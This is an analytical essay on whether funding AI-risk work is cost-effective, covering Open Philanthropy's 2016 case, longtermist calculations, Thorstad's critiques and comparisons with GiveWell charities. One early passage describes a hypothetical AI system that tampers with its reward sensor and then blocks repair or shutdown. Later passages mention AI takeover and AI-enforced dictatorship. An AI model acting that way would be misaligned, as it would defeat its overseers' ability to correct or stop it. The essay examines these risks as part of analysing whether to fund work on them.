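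Deep learning had already shown that one general method could work on many tasks. In an image recognition contest, the best team's error rate fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 3.6 percent in 2015, compared with 5.1 percent for a trained person. Karnofsky thought one to three more advances of similar generality might be enough for transformative AI. The advisers' combined estimates also pointed to at least a 10 percent chance. But he hadn't published the list, and he told readers he didn't expect to convince them.

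Karnofsky expected AI to do more good than harm overall. One danger was that a dictator or a terrorist group would use AI to develop an enormously powerful technology. Another was an accident, in which a capable system pursued a goal that its programmers had specified badly, or behaved dangerously in a situation it had not met in testing. Developers racing each other might skip precautions. Karnofsky's rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, because people would try to prevent it. In its 2015 investigation, Open Philanthropy had suggested that misuse could matter as much as loss of control. Amodei was particularly worried about AI that helped run a country's military strategy, which could upset nuclear deterrence if rivals anticipated it.

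Open Philanthropy also worked on US policy, where the most ambitious reforms might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Karnofsky thought the stakes in AI were so much higher that they outweighed a 90 percent chance that transformative AI would not arrive within 20 years.

### Who was working on the problem

In 2015 Open Philanthropy listed five organisations that worked on risks from AI. MIRI had raised about $1.24 million in 2014, and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute had an annual budget of about $1 million, only part of which it spent on AI. The other three were too new to have published figures. By comparison, Google had bought the AI company DeepMind for $500 million, and OpenAI's funders had committed $1 billion.

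By May 2016, Musk, who had paid for most of the Future of Life Institute's grants, was concentrating on OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy knew of no other private funder working on the risks on a similar scale. Few people at the specialist organisations had much experience in mainstream AI research, and mainstream researchers had little professional incentive to study the risks. A year later, Dewey (2017), who by then was in charge of Open Philanthropy's work on AI, reported in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* that few other funders had entered the field.

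### Whether anything useful could be done

Karnofsky had long considered the cause important and neglected. His biggest reservation was about tractability. Transformative AI might be more than 100 years away, and he used to think AI would work so differently by then that early technical research would be irrelevant. The 2015 investigation raised a related worry, that other people would do the most important work once the danger was closer and easier to understand.

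His 20-year estimate made him less worried about this, because early research was more likely to be relevant if transformative AI came soon. He had also learned of technical problems that researchers could start on immediately. For example, a very capable system trained by reinforcement learning and acting in the real world could maximize its reward by tampering with the sensor that reports it, then preventing anyone from repairing the sensor or switching the system off. It might discover this strategy only after its developers had tested and deployed it. Researchers would need to design a system that pursues a goal in the world rather than a sensor reading, even though it can observe that goal only indirectly.

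Karnofsky thought that funding this research would increase the number of people who understood the problem, even if the research produced no useful results. He believed that philanthropists were good at giving new fields steady support, and Open Philanthropy was already taking this approach to immigration and macroeconomic policy.

Dewey explained the strategy by comparing two futures. In one, transformative AI comes as a surprise and few people have made a career of thinking about it. In the other, established fields study it, and their members have spent years criticising each other's work. He thought humanity's prospects were much better in the second. He also thought training PhD students was one of the best ways to prepare, even if transformative AI came soon. He was much less sure how to find people who could advise governments and companies, because no academic field taught the right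 mix of skills.

Dewey pointed out that nobody can rerun history to see which grants help, but a funder can at least measure how a field grows. That measure is practical, but a field can double in size without making anything safer, and Dewey acknowledged that growing the field might be the wrong strategy.

Karnofsky concluded only that the work had reasonable potential to be tractable, which he thought was enough given how important and neglected the problem was. That follows from the formula, in which high importance can make up for low tractability unless tractability is zero. Karnofsky admitted that the work might be futile, in which case it would be.

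### Conversations with AI researchers

To test these views, Karnofsky and his colleagues asked to speak to 35 AI researchers they weren't already close to, and made a particular effort to find sceptics. They had spoken to 25 by the time Open Philanthropy published the case. About three-quarters of those 25 were tenure-track academics or senior researchers at companies, and the rest were students and junior researchers.

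They found fewer strong sceptics than they expected. Most of the researchers seemed generally supportive, but most hadn't spent much time on the subject, so their support was weak evidence that the danger was real, though better evidence that researchers would not find Open Philanthropy's plans absurd. Some may also have been reluctant to criticise a possible funder. Karnofsky said the conversations had made him only slightly more positive.

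The interviews may also understate scepticism, because a few prominent researchers who seemed likely to be very sceptical had declined to talk. If "a couple" of the 25 means two, strong sceptics made up 8 percent of the people interviewed. If all ten people who were not interviewed were also strong sceptics, the figure would be 12 out of 35, or 34 percent. That assumption is extreme, but readers cannot check the true figure because the conversations were confidential.

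### The doubts Karnofsky published

Karnofsky ended his case with a list of reservations:

- His estimate of when transformative AI might arrive was highly debatable, and he had not been able to share everything behind it.
- He and his staff might be in an "echo chamber", with their closest advisers and other effective altruists reinforcing their views.
- More publicity could lead to exaggerated media stories and premature regulation.
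- AI companies and other researchers might do all the relevant work without Open Philanthropy's help.
- It might be impossible to make useful plans for a distant and poorly understood danger.
- Catastrophic accidents might turn out to be fairly easy to prevent.

The possibility of an echo chamber is especially troubling because the 10 percent estimate relied so heavily on Karnofsky's friends. He had already defended taking their advice in his essay on hits-based giving. He argued that if a few grants account for most of a funder's impact, ignoring the people who best share its values could mean missing one of those grants. His staff were supposed to tell decision-makers about personal connections, look for the best counter-arguments and consult colleagues without such ties. However, in August 2017 Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the organisations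 it worked with, which made it harder for outsiders to judge how well these precautions worked.

### Why the case doesn't need astronomical numbers

Karnofsky had spent years criticising people who multiplied tiny probabilities by enormous payoffs, and he explained why he thought his own argument was different. He based his estimate of at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI on his staff's investigation, not on the fact that nobody could prove the chance was lower. He would have settled on a lower figure if the investigation had found a longer and more varied list of open problems, or if his advisers had given lower estimates. He also thought he could tell a 10 percent chance from a smaller one. For example, he gave no more than a 5 percent chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years.

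With a probability of this size, the problem can be important even if only people alive today count. Suppose that transformative AI has a 10 percent chance of arriving and, if it does, a 2 percent chance of killing everyone. With about seven billion people alive, that is 14 million expected deaths. (The 2 percent is only an example, and Karnofsky offered no such figure.)

Karnofsky's 10 percent estimate covered only the chance that transformative AI would arrive. The case for spending money also depends on how likely transformative AI is to cause a catastrophe and how much grants would lower that risk, and he didn't put a number on either. A donor could accept the 10 percent and still decide not to give, after applying Karnofsky's 2011 argument about rough estimates to the effect of the grants.

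### Objections to the three criteria

*ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* is a sympathetic but critical guide to back-of-the-envelope calculations that use importance, tractability and neglectedness. It warns of "conclusion-laundering", in which people put their opinions into the formula as numbers and get back the same opinions, which now look more rigorous.

This can happen through a rule of thumb that problems rarely differ in tractability by more than a factor of 100. Suppose a charity wants to vaccinate 100 people, and someone redefines its cause to include another 100,000 who live in a war zone and are almost impossible to reach. The cause is now about 1,000 times as important, but its tractability has fallen by a factor of about 1,000, because a donation still pays to vaccinate the same people. If we assume tractability can fall by only a factor of 100, the donation seems to do ten times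 as much good as before.

Donors can easily make the same mistake with AI. They might measure the problem's importance by everything that could go wrong, then fund technical alignment research, which does little to stop a dictator from misusing a system that works perfectly. The guide's remedy is to count only the part of the problem that the proposed work could affect. Karnofsky partly did this by separating misuse from accidents, but he did not estimate how much of either danger his grants could remove.

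A funder can also define a problem broadly when judging its importance and narrowly when counting the money spent on it. Open Philanthropy counted organisations that worked specifically on the risks. But some researchers told Dewey that making AI safe was closely tied to making it useful, so developers would solve both problems together. If they were right, some of the companies' ordinary research budgets should have counted too, and the cause was much less neglected than it looked. Others told him that nobody knew how to approach many of the problems, and most researchers' views were somewhere in between. The count was therefore reasonable if safety needed separate work, but researchers disagreed about whether it did.

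Returns may not diminish at first either. Dewey described a new field as a chicken-and-egg problem, because it needs professors to supervise students, students who want to work on the subject, and workshops where they can meet. The first grants may achieve little until all three are in place. In that case, neglectedness is a reason for a large funder to make a long commitment, but it gives a small donor little reason to give alone.

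Defenders of the criteria can reply that the criteria help decide what to investigate, and that better estimates should replace them later. In its health work, for instance, Coefficient Giving also compares how much good an extra dollar does in different areas. Supporters of the AI programme had no comparable measurements, so the first rough judgement mattered much more. *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* considers the criteria most reliable for comparing narrow, similar problems such as malaria and diabetes, but AI risk and malaria are very different problems. The guide also suggests working out what extra money would pay for and estimating the value of that instead. This would have been difficult in 2016, because Karnofsky had found few projects ready for funding.

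## The argument from future generations and its critics

Karnofsky thought AI risk could be important even if only people alive today count. Many philosophers who support work on AI risk are longtermists, who think most of what is at stake is the lives of future people who will exist only if humanity survives. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, define longtermism roughly as the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. The three editors don't all accept the case for it. Hilary Greaves defends a particularly strong version, and David Thorstad has criticised the arithmetic behind it in several papers.

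### Counting future people

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own. He assumed about 10¹³ stars with room for ten billion people around each, which makes 10²³ people at any one time. If each lived for about a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would mean that more than ten trillion people never lived. If computers could run human minds, he estimated, the loss would be far larger, about 10²⁹ lives a second.

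Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, should put safety far ahead of speed, even though this argument seems to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could speed up or delay progress by only years or decades. If the settled future lasts a billion years, raising the probability that it happens at all by one percentage point is worth ten million years of it.

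Ten years later, Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, gave a version that leaves out other planets and computer minds. He supposed that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time:

10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

One millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁸. Lowering existential risk by that much is therefore worth

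10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

or 100 million. With computer minds the future could hold 10⁵² lives. Bostrom gave that figure a 1 percent chance of being right, and calculated that removing a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point of risk would still be worth 10²⁰ lives. (His own inputs give 10³⁰, so he understated his case by a factor of ten billion.)

He thought that people who aren't utilitarians should also care about preventing extinction. He quoted the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the future of humanity as a vast shared project that deserves some loyalty, and he suggested that each generation may have a duty to preserve what its ancestors handed down. These reasons hold even if the sums are wrong, but they don't show that preventing extinction is millions of times more important than preventing malaria, as the sums seem to.

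Nick Beckstead made a more general argument in his doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). He reasoned that humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years, so the expected value of the future is astronomically great, and that some of the things people could do now would change its course by more than a negligible amount. He concluded that what matters most is doing what is best for the path our descendants follow. He wrote about the path rather than extinction alone because a civilisation could survive and still turn out much worse than it might have been.

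Beckstead's dissertation relies on several assumptions about value, including that extra people with good lives make the world better, that the value of a life does not depend on when it is lived, and that donors should be neutral about risk. In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, an outline of the project, Beckstead accepted that if such assumptions were significantly relaxed, the far future would matter much less and health in developing countries would become more pressing.

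### Strong longtermism

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) tried to show that the conclusion holds for actual spending decisions. They define strong longtermism as the claim that, in the most important decisions people face today, the best options and those close to the best are also close to the best for the far future, and do much more good in the far future than in the near future. They define the far future as everything after roughly the next 100 years.

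They used mosquito nets as their benchmark for helping people in the near future. At about $4,000 per life saved, $100 saves 0.025 lives. They then estimated how many lives $100 would save if donors spent it on reducing different risks. The answer depends on how many people will live in the future, so they tried three figures. Their main estimate was 10²⁴. The lowest, 10¹⁴, assumes ten billion lives per century for a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species lasts.

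| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |

For AI, they assumed at least a 0.1 percent chance this century of a catastrophe as bad as extinction, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1 percent of such catastrophes. The money would therefore lower the risk by 0.001 percentage points, or 10⁻⁵. A $100 donation is a ten-millionth of that sum, so it would lower the risk by 10⁻¹². Multiplied by 10¹⁴ future lives, that comes to 100 lives.

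With the lowest estimate of future lives, AI is the only one of the three causes that is more cost-effective than bed nets, and it also has the weakest evidence. The asteroid figures draw on an actual survey of the sky with a known cost. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that they have no hard quantitative evidence for AI safety. Their 0.1 percent figure is a cautious reading of surveys in which experts tended to say 1 to 10 percent, but their claim about what $1 billion would achieve is their own judgement.

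### Thorstad's model

These calculations multiply a small change in probability by a huge number of future lives. But humanity has to survive century after century to reach that number. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) examined what happens if the danger never goes away, starting from a simple model he credits to Toby Ord.

Let v be the value of one century of human life and r the risk of extinction in each century. Humanity has a (1 − r) chance of surviving this century, a (1 − r)² chance of surviving the next one too, and so on. The expected value of the future is

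v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20 percent, the whole future is worth only 4v. If r is 0.1 percent, it is worth 999v.

Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. If humanity survives this century, it gets v for the century itself plus a future worth v(1 − r)/r, and these add up to v/r. The cut raises the chance of surviving by f × r. The gain is therefore

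f × r × v/r = f × v

The answer does not depend on the risk r. If r is 20 percent and f is 10 percent, this century's risk falls from 20 to 18 percent, and the value of the future rises from 0.80 × 5v = 4v to 0.82 × 5v = 4.1v, a gain of 0.1v. If r is only 0.1 percent, a 10 percent cut changes the probability much less but protects a much longer future, so the gain is again 0.1v.

Many people who want to reduce existential risk also think the risk is high. Ord put it at one in six by 2100. In Thorstad's model, a higher risk does not strengthen the case for reducing it, although they tend to assume that it does. The level of risk makes no difference when donors remove a fixed fraction of it, and a higher level weakens the case when they remove a fixed number of percentage points. Cutting the risk from 20 to 19 percent is worth 0.05v, while cutting it from 2 to 1 percent is worth 0.5v.

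A gain of 0.1v is still very large. If a century contains ten billion lives, the gain is worth a billion of them. Thorstad claims that it isn't *astronomical*, so donors have to ask what it costs, as they would for any other cause. Suppose that Greaves and MacAskill are right that $100 lowers the risk by 10⁻¹², but that humanity faces a constant 20 percent risk per century. The gain is then 10⁻¹² × 5v, or 0.05 lives, instead of a trillion. That is twice what the same $100 would save if spent on nets, but the advantage disappears if the money is only half as effective at lowering the risk as they guessed.

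Thorstad tried several ways of making the model more generous:

- If each century is more valuable than the last, so that the second is worth 2v and the third 3v, the 10 percent cut is worth 0.5v at a constant 20 percent risk. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the cut is worth 4.5v.
- If it grows with the cube, as it might if people spread through space in every direction, the cut is worth about 60v.
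- If donors could somehow cut the risk by 10 percent in every future century at once, the gain would be five-ninths of v.

Faster growth strengthens the case, but much more when the risk is low. With quadratic growth, the same cut is worth nearly 50,000v if the risk is 0.2 percent per century. So people who think the risk is high and permanent have the hardest time reaching astronomical numbers.

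### A time of perils

A longtermist can reply that the danger is high now but will fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" after they develop technology powerful enough to destroy them, and that those that learn to control it become fairly safe.

Suppose that the risk is 20 percent this century and falls to q = 0.01 percent in every later century. If humanity survives this century, it gets v plus a future worth v(1 − q)/q, which together make v/q, or 10,000v. A 10 percent cut in this century's risk raises the chance of getting there by two percentage points, so it is worth

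0.02 × 10,000v = 200v

That is 2,000 times as much as before, and the cut is now worth more if today's risk is higher. Its value depends heavily on how long the dangerous period lasts and how safe humanity is afterwards. The table gives the value of the same 10 percent cut, counting this century among the dangerous ones. The figures for two or more dangerous centuries are Thorstad's.

| Dangerous centuries | 1% risk afterwards | 0.1% risk afterwards | 0.01% risk afterwards |
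|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2v | 20v | 200v |
| 2 | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 5 | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
| 20 | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3v |

Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20 percent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend and a long life follows, it makes sense to spend heavily on staying alive. If it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

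Thorstad considered three reasons to expect the danger to pass and found none convincing. The first is that humanity will grow wiser, but the writers who hope for this say little about why it should happen or how it would reduce the risk so much. The second comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, in whose economic model rich societies gradually spend more on safety because they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose. Thorstad objects that the worst risks come from new technology rather than consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. For instance, a system that can push asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it. The third is that people will settle other planets. This would protect humanity from asteroids, but a few colonists on Mars would probably not stop a superintelligent machine that had taken over Earth.

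### What AI would have to do

Thorstad's case against the time of perils is incomplete because he does not answer the argument that matters most for donors to AI safety, which is that AI itself could end the time of perils. He mentions this argument in a footnote, with the example of an AI that brings civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks, but leaves it aside because it raises too many questions for one paper.

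The 200v figure holds only if powerful AI arrives soon. If humanity lives through ten dangerous centuries before AI makes it safe, the value drops to about 27v.

AI would also have to reduce every serious risk, not just the risk from AI. Suppose developers solve the alignment problem, but wars and engineered viruses still carry a 1 percent risk of extinction per century. The cut is then worth 2v. To bring the total down to 0.01 percent, someone would have to stop terrorists from using AI to design a virus, for example, and careless developers from building a more powerful system that nobody can control.

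The protection would also have to last for a very long time. At a risk of 0.01 percent per century, humanity can expect to survive for about a million years. If AI kept people that safe for only a thousand years and the risk then returned to 20 percent, the cut in risk would be worth about 0.3v, not much more than in the simple model.

Bostrom gave some reasons to think such lasting safety is possible. A civilisation that had developed nearly all possible technology would have few dangerous discoveries left to make. It could ask superintelligent advisers to look for threats, and it might have colonies that would survive the loss of one planet. He also thought it might need to solve its global coordination problems to avoid decline.

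But the power to prevent every catastrophe for a million years could also be used to enforce a dictatorship for that long. Greaves and MacAskill describe an authoritarian leader who uses an AI police force and an AI army to remove all opposition, then hands control to an AI successor that can copy itself indefinitely. Humanity might survive for a very long time in that world, but the later centuries might be worth far less than v. So AI would have to make humanity safe without locking in a bad government.

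These conditions are demanding, but a donor needn't be confident that all of them will be met. Suppose a donor assigns a 5 percent chance to the 200v case and a 95 percent chance to a constant risk of 20 percent. The expected gain is 0.05 × 200v + 0.95 × 0.1v, or about 10v, a hundred times the gain under constant risk alone. This is a good reply to anyone who treats Thorstad's model as a refutation, because his arguments make lasting safety look doubtful but don't bring its probability close to zero. However, the answer now depends almost entirely on the most hopeful scenario. If the later risk were one in a million per century, that scenario would be worth 20,000v instead of 200v, and nobody has much basis for choosing between the two figures. If the 5 percent shrinks far enough, Karnofsky's doubts about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous benefits also become relevant again.

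### Further charges of error

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, returned to Bostrom's 100 million lives. To collect all 10¹⁶ future lives, humanity would have to survive for ten million centuries. Even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long requires

(1 − r)^10,000,000 = 10⁻⁸

and solving for r gives a risk of just under two in a million per century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent, or about 100,000 times higher. What looks like a trivial reduction in risk could therefore require an enormous change, most of it in centuries that people today can't do much about.

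Thorstad concedes that Bostrom's claim isn't strictly false. It holds if nothing else would destroy humanity after it escaped the danger in question, so the dispute is again about whether humanity is in a time of perils. But Bostrom expects safety partly because of space colonies, which he left out of the 10¹⁶ to keep it conservative, so he can't easily use them to defend that figure.

Another charge is that longtermists study one danger and forget the others. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie had estimated the value of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk from engineered or natural diseases by 1 percent. They assumed that Earth would otherwise support ten billion people for a million years. Under one of their three estimates of the danger, each year of life saved would cost $18 to $50. Thorstad added a total extinction risk of 20 percent per century, which raised the cost to between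 $7,100 and $20,000 because most of the future people they counted would never exist anyway. When he also assumed that the money reduced the risk only in this century, the cost was $35,000 to $100,000. His benchmark for GiveWell's best programmes was about $100 per year of life saved.

He got better results with a total risk of 1 percent per century, but at $1,800 to $5,000 the spending was still much less cost-effective than GiveWell's programmes. The correction would be smaller for AI if AI makes up most of the total risk, because fewer other dangers would remain to cancel the benefit. The correction matters more for a donor who worries about several dangers equally.

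Thorstad's last charge is that longtermists often assume future people will be as numerous as Earth or space can support, although standard demographic models give a significant chance that the population will fall well below one billion. Greaves and MacAskill had answered this kind of doubt by arguing that even a 50 percent chance of no future people only halves the expected number. A 1 percent chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years, instead of ten billion per century for one million years, would multiply it by about 100. Their arithmetic is right, but the result again depends on a small chance of a very large future.

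The journal version of *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2024) argues that correcting these errors could threaten the moral case for existential risk work. The errors matter, but none of them shows that AI safety is a bad use of money. *High risk, low reward* itself allows that some projects may be cheap enough to justify by their benefits to people alive today.

### People who may never exist

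All these sums count a future person's life as a benefit that someone loses if that life never happens. Many people find this odd, because if humanity died out painlessly, the people who would have been born later would not be there to miss anything. Philosophers use the term "person-affecting" for views on which, roughly, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody.

In 2003, Bostrom considered how a utilitarian with a person-affecting view should regard extinction. Sudden extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of about six billion people. He concluded that this made it a very important problem, but not one that automatically outweighed world poverty, hunger and disease. He added that some people already alive might live long enough to benefit from very advanced technology, which would give them an enormous personal stake in the future. But they would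 then have a reason to want the technology developed soon, before they died of old age, as well as safely. A donor who thinks this way might oppose slowing down AI development even if doing so lowered the risk somewhat.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that AI risk is different from most extinction risks. An AI that took over might fill the galaxy with other conscious machines, and a dictator might want billions of followers. In these cases the future population would be large either way, so people working on AI safety are trying to make those lives better rather than to bring them into existence. This reply works for many person-affecting views, but not for narrow ones on which futures containing different people can't be compared. The original objection would also still apply if the AI killed everyone and left no conscious beings behind. A donor who accepts the objection therefore has more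 reason to work against permanent dictatorship or suffering machines than against extinction.

A related view is that creating happy people makes the world no better, but creating miserable people makes it worse. In *What does the future ask of us?*, Mogensen thinks one can still argue on this view that the long-run future is overwhelmingly important, given further assumptions. But the view is an awkward basis for preventing extinction, because future misery would count against survival while future happiness would not count in its favour. Greaves and MacAskill point out that even if a long future were bad overall, making AI safer could still be worthwhile because it could make that future less bad.

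Some people accept that future lives matter but give them less weight the later they come. At a discount of 1 percent a year, a life a thousand years from now counts for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest discount would defeat their argument. Most moral philosophers reject such discounting, since it is hard to see why a person's date of birth should make their suffering matter less. In Thorstad's model, later lives count for less even without this preference, because those people may never be born. A constant 20 percent existential risk per century has the same effect as discounting the future by about 0.22 percent a year.

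### Cluelessness

Another objection is that nobody knows what effect today's actions will have in a thousand years. Philosophers call this cluelessness. In its simplest form, it applies to everything people do. A shopping trip may delay a stranger by a minute, change which child the stranger later conceives, and so change later history. Greaves and MacAskill think these effects cancel out, because the trip is as likely to lead to a future saint as to a future tyrant. They argue that research on AI safety is different because it has an intended effect and is more likely to succeed than to backfire.

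Greaves and MacAskill take more seriously the possibility that longtermists have overlooked something crucial. A longtermist in the Middle Ages might have done the most good by bringing about the scientific revolution sooner, but nobody would have thought of it, and the longtermist might have tried to spread Christianity by force instead. They reply that people can only act on what they know, and that a decision can be reasonable even if later generations see that it was wrong. They also suggest that donors who feel clueless could pay for research into what would help, or invest the money until someone knows more.

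That is a fair account of rationality, but the medieval example is still evidence of how well such plans tend to work. A huge future raises the stakes of mistakes as well as successes. Suppose a programme has a 55 percent chance of lowering the risk by some amount and a 45 percent chance of raising it by the same amount. Its expected benefit is a tenth of what supporters would calculate by assuming success. If those chances are reversed, the programme does astronomical expected harm.

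Greaves and MacAskill also have some sympathy with the complaint that their probabilities are arbitrary. They give an example of assumptions under which nets would do more good. If there will be 10¹⁴ future people, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001 percent, and $1 billion would reduce that chance by a proportional 0.001 percent, then $100 spent on AI safety saves only 0.001 lives. They consider this combination of assumptions unreasonable. But Thorstad's constant 20 percent risk implies about 4 × 10¹⁰ future lives rather than 10¹⁴, so a critic who assumes that level of risk can be much less pessimistic about AI safety work and still prefer nets.

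### What the argument meant to funders

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad writes that longtermism has shifted money from global health and poverty to existential risk. He doesn't give figures, and it is hard to separate longtermism's influence from that of other arguments for the same grants.

Calculations about astronomical numbers of future people play a small part in Karnofsky's own account. He had criticised such calculations for years, and when he made AI a priority in 2016, he explained that his case didn't depend on them.

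The argument may still have influenced Open Philanthropy through its staff. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, interviewed Beckstead about his dissertation on the subject and noted that he had already worked for GiveWell as a summer research analyst. Two years later Beckstead was helping to choose AI grants. He presumably took the far future into account, though this doesn't show how much the argument affected the size of the budget.

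Open Philanthropy's spending suggests that it never took these estimates literally. Greaves and MacAskill reported in 2021 that it was the only major foundation with AI safety and policy as a key focus, and that it spent less than $30 million a year on them. If $100 could save a trillion lives through AI safety and only 0.025 through bed nets, there would be no good reason to buy nets while AI safety projects still needed money. Yet the organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, still funds GiveWell's recommendations.

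## Cost per life saved: comparing AI risk with GiveWell's charities

A donor who counts only people alive today can still ask whether work on AI risk saves lives more cheaply than mosquito nets do. *Ethics of existential risk* points out that an existential catastrophe could be among the worst things imaginable even if people who don't exist yet have no moral weight, because it would cut short the life of everyone now alive.

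That is about 8.2 billion people. Suppose that $1 billion of spending lowers the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. The number of lives it saves in expectation is

8,200,000,000 × 0.0001 = 820,000

so each life costs about $1,220. If a good health charity saves a life for $5,000, the work on AI saves about four times as many lives per dollar.

The sum also works backwards. If a health charity spends C dollars to save a life, $1 billion of work on AI does equally well when

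cut in risk = $1 billion ÷ (8.2 billion × C)

With C at $5,000, the break-even cut is about 0.0024 percentage points. A donor who thinks $1 billion buys a bigger cut than that should prefer AI, and a donor who thinks it buys a smaller one should prefer the health charity. (Karnofsky would want the donor to discount a rough estimate of the cut before making the comparison.)

### What GiveWell's charities spend to save a life

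GiveWell's own average is around $4,500, which raises the break-even cut to 0.0027 percentage points, or about one in 37,000. GiveWell (2021) also gives a figure, last updated in November 2025, for each of the four programmes its top charities run. Each is a weighted average over grants made from 2022 through 2024, rounded up to the nearest $500. The last column applies the formula above.

| Programme | Cost per life saved | Break-even cut for $1 billion (percentage points) |
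|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 | 0.0035 |
| Malaria medicine | $4,000 | 0.0030 |
| Payments to encourage infant vaccination | $4,500 | 0.0027 |
| Mosquito nets | $5,500 | 0.0022 |

To show where such figures come from, GiveWell (2024) worked through a grant for malaria medicine in Nigeria, where $3,000 saves about one life:

1. A monthly course of medicine costs about $1.37 to deliver, so $3,000 pays for 2,189 courses.
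2. A child needs 4.4 courses on average to get through the malaria season, so the money protects 498 children.
3. Without the medicine, about 4.1 children would die of malaria in a year. This includes some older children who don't get the medicine but are less likely to catch malaria when the younger ones are protected.
4. About 70 percent of those deaths, or 2.9, would happen during the season.
5. The medicine prevents 46 percent of them, or 1.3.
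6. Some other funders will respond to the grant by moving their own money to other programmes. After an adjustment for this, the donation saves 1.0 life.

Some of these inputs have stronger evidence than others. The 46 percent comes from academic studies of the medicine. The 70 percent is a rough estimate that combines one study with guidance from the World Health Organization. The last step requires GiveWell's staff to predict what other funders will do. GiveWell calls its cost-effectiveness numbers "extremely rough".

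The cost also varies a lot from place to place. GiveWell estimated that saving a life with the same medicine cost about $3,500 in the Nigerian state of Borno and $6,500 in Togo, where it costs twice as much to reach each child.

A more serious doubt is whether the medicine saves different children each year. If a few very frail children would die in any year they went without it, GiveWell may be counting the same lives repeatedly. GiveWell's *Are our Top Charities saving the same lives each year?* works out the worst case. Suppose a five-year programme covers a million children and prevents 2,500 deaths a year. GiveWell would normally count 12,500 lives saved, but if the programme saves the same 2,500 children each year, the true number is 80 percent lower. The malaria medicine would then cost $20,000 per life instead of $4,000, and the break-even cut would fall to 0.0006 percentage points.

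Future grants may also cost more per life saved than the average past grant. GiveWell funds the most cost-effective opportunities first, so it expects the cost per life to rise as it gives away more money. It expects to grant over $1 billion in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025. GiveWell uses the good done by giving cash to very poor people as a benchmark, and it has lowered the minimum for a grant from 8 times this benchmark to 6 times (GiveWell 2026). The least effective programme it will fund can therefore cost a third more for the same amount of good. If the average cost per life also rose by a third, to $6,000, the break-even cut would be 0.0020 percentage points.

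### The number nobody has measured

Together, these doubts change GiveWell's figure by a factor of perhaps five or ten. The size of the cut in extinction risk is far more uncertain, because nobody has measured it or can measure it directly. At the break-even cut, an experimenter who could rerun the century would need about 37,000 runs with the extra $1 billion and 37,000 without it to expect a difference of one extinction.

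The table shows what share of the risk $1 billion would have to remove to match a health charity that saves a life for $4,500.

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Share of that risk $1 billion must remove |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.027% |
| 1% | 0.27% |
| 0.1% | 2.7% |
| 0.01% | 27% |

If the chance is 10 percent, the money needs to prevent only one catastrophe in about 3,700. Many people would find it easy to believe that $1 billion of competent work could do that, partly because the number is too small for anyone to have a feel for it. One in 37,000 and one in 3.7 million both seem modest, but work that is a bargain at the first would be a waste of money at the second.

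The comparison so far also counts every life equally, but a donor might count years of life instead. Malaria mostly kills small children, while extinction would kill people of every age. In the estimate below, Gregory Lewis assumes that an average victim of extinction would lose 32.5 years. If so, and if a child saved from malaria lives another 60 years, a year of life costs about $75 through GiveWell's charities and about $38 through the hypothetical AI work that saved a life for $1,220. The AI work still costs less, but by a factor of two instead of nearly four, and the break-even cut rises to 0.005 percentage points.

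### Lewis's estimate for people alive today

Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, wanted to know how good a buy extinction prevention would be for someone who sees no value in creating new people. He believed that nobody had worked it out before. He started with these inputs:

- The world had 7.6 billion people with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so extinction would cost 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in all.
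- The risk of extinction from all causes was 1 percent over the century, spread evenly, which is one in 10,000 each year.
- Spending $1 billion a year would remove 1 percent of that risk. He borrowed this from Millett and Snyder-Beattie, whose work on pandemics Thorstad later criticised.

With these values, one year's spending saves

247 billion × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 247,000 years of life

at about $4,000 each. Lewis used a range of values for each input rather than a single one. He got about 330,000 years of life for the $1 billion, and a cost per year of $1,500 to $26,000, with a mean of $9,200.

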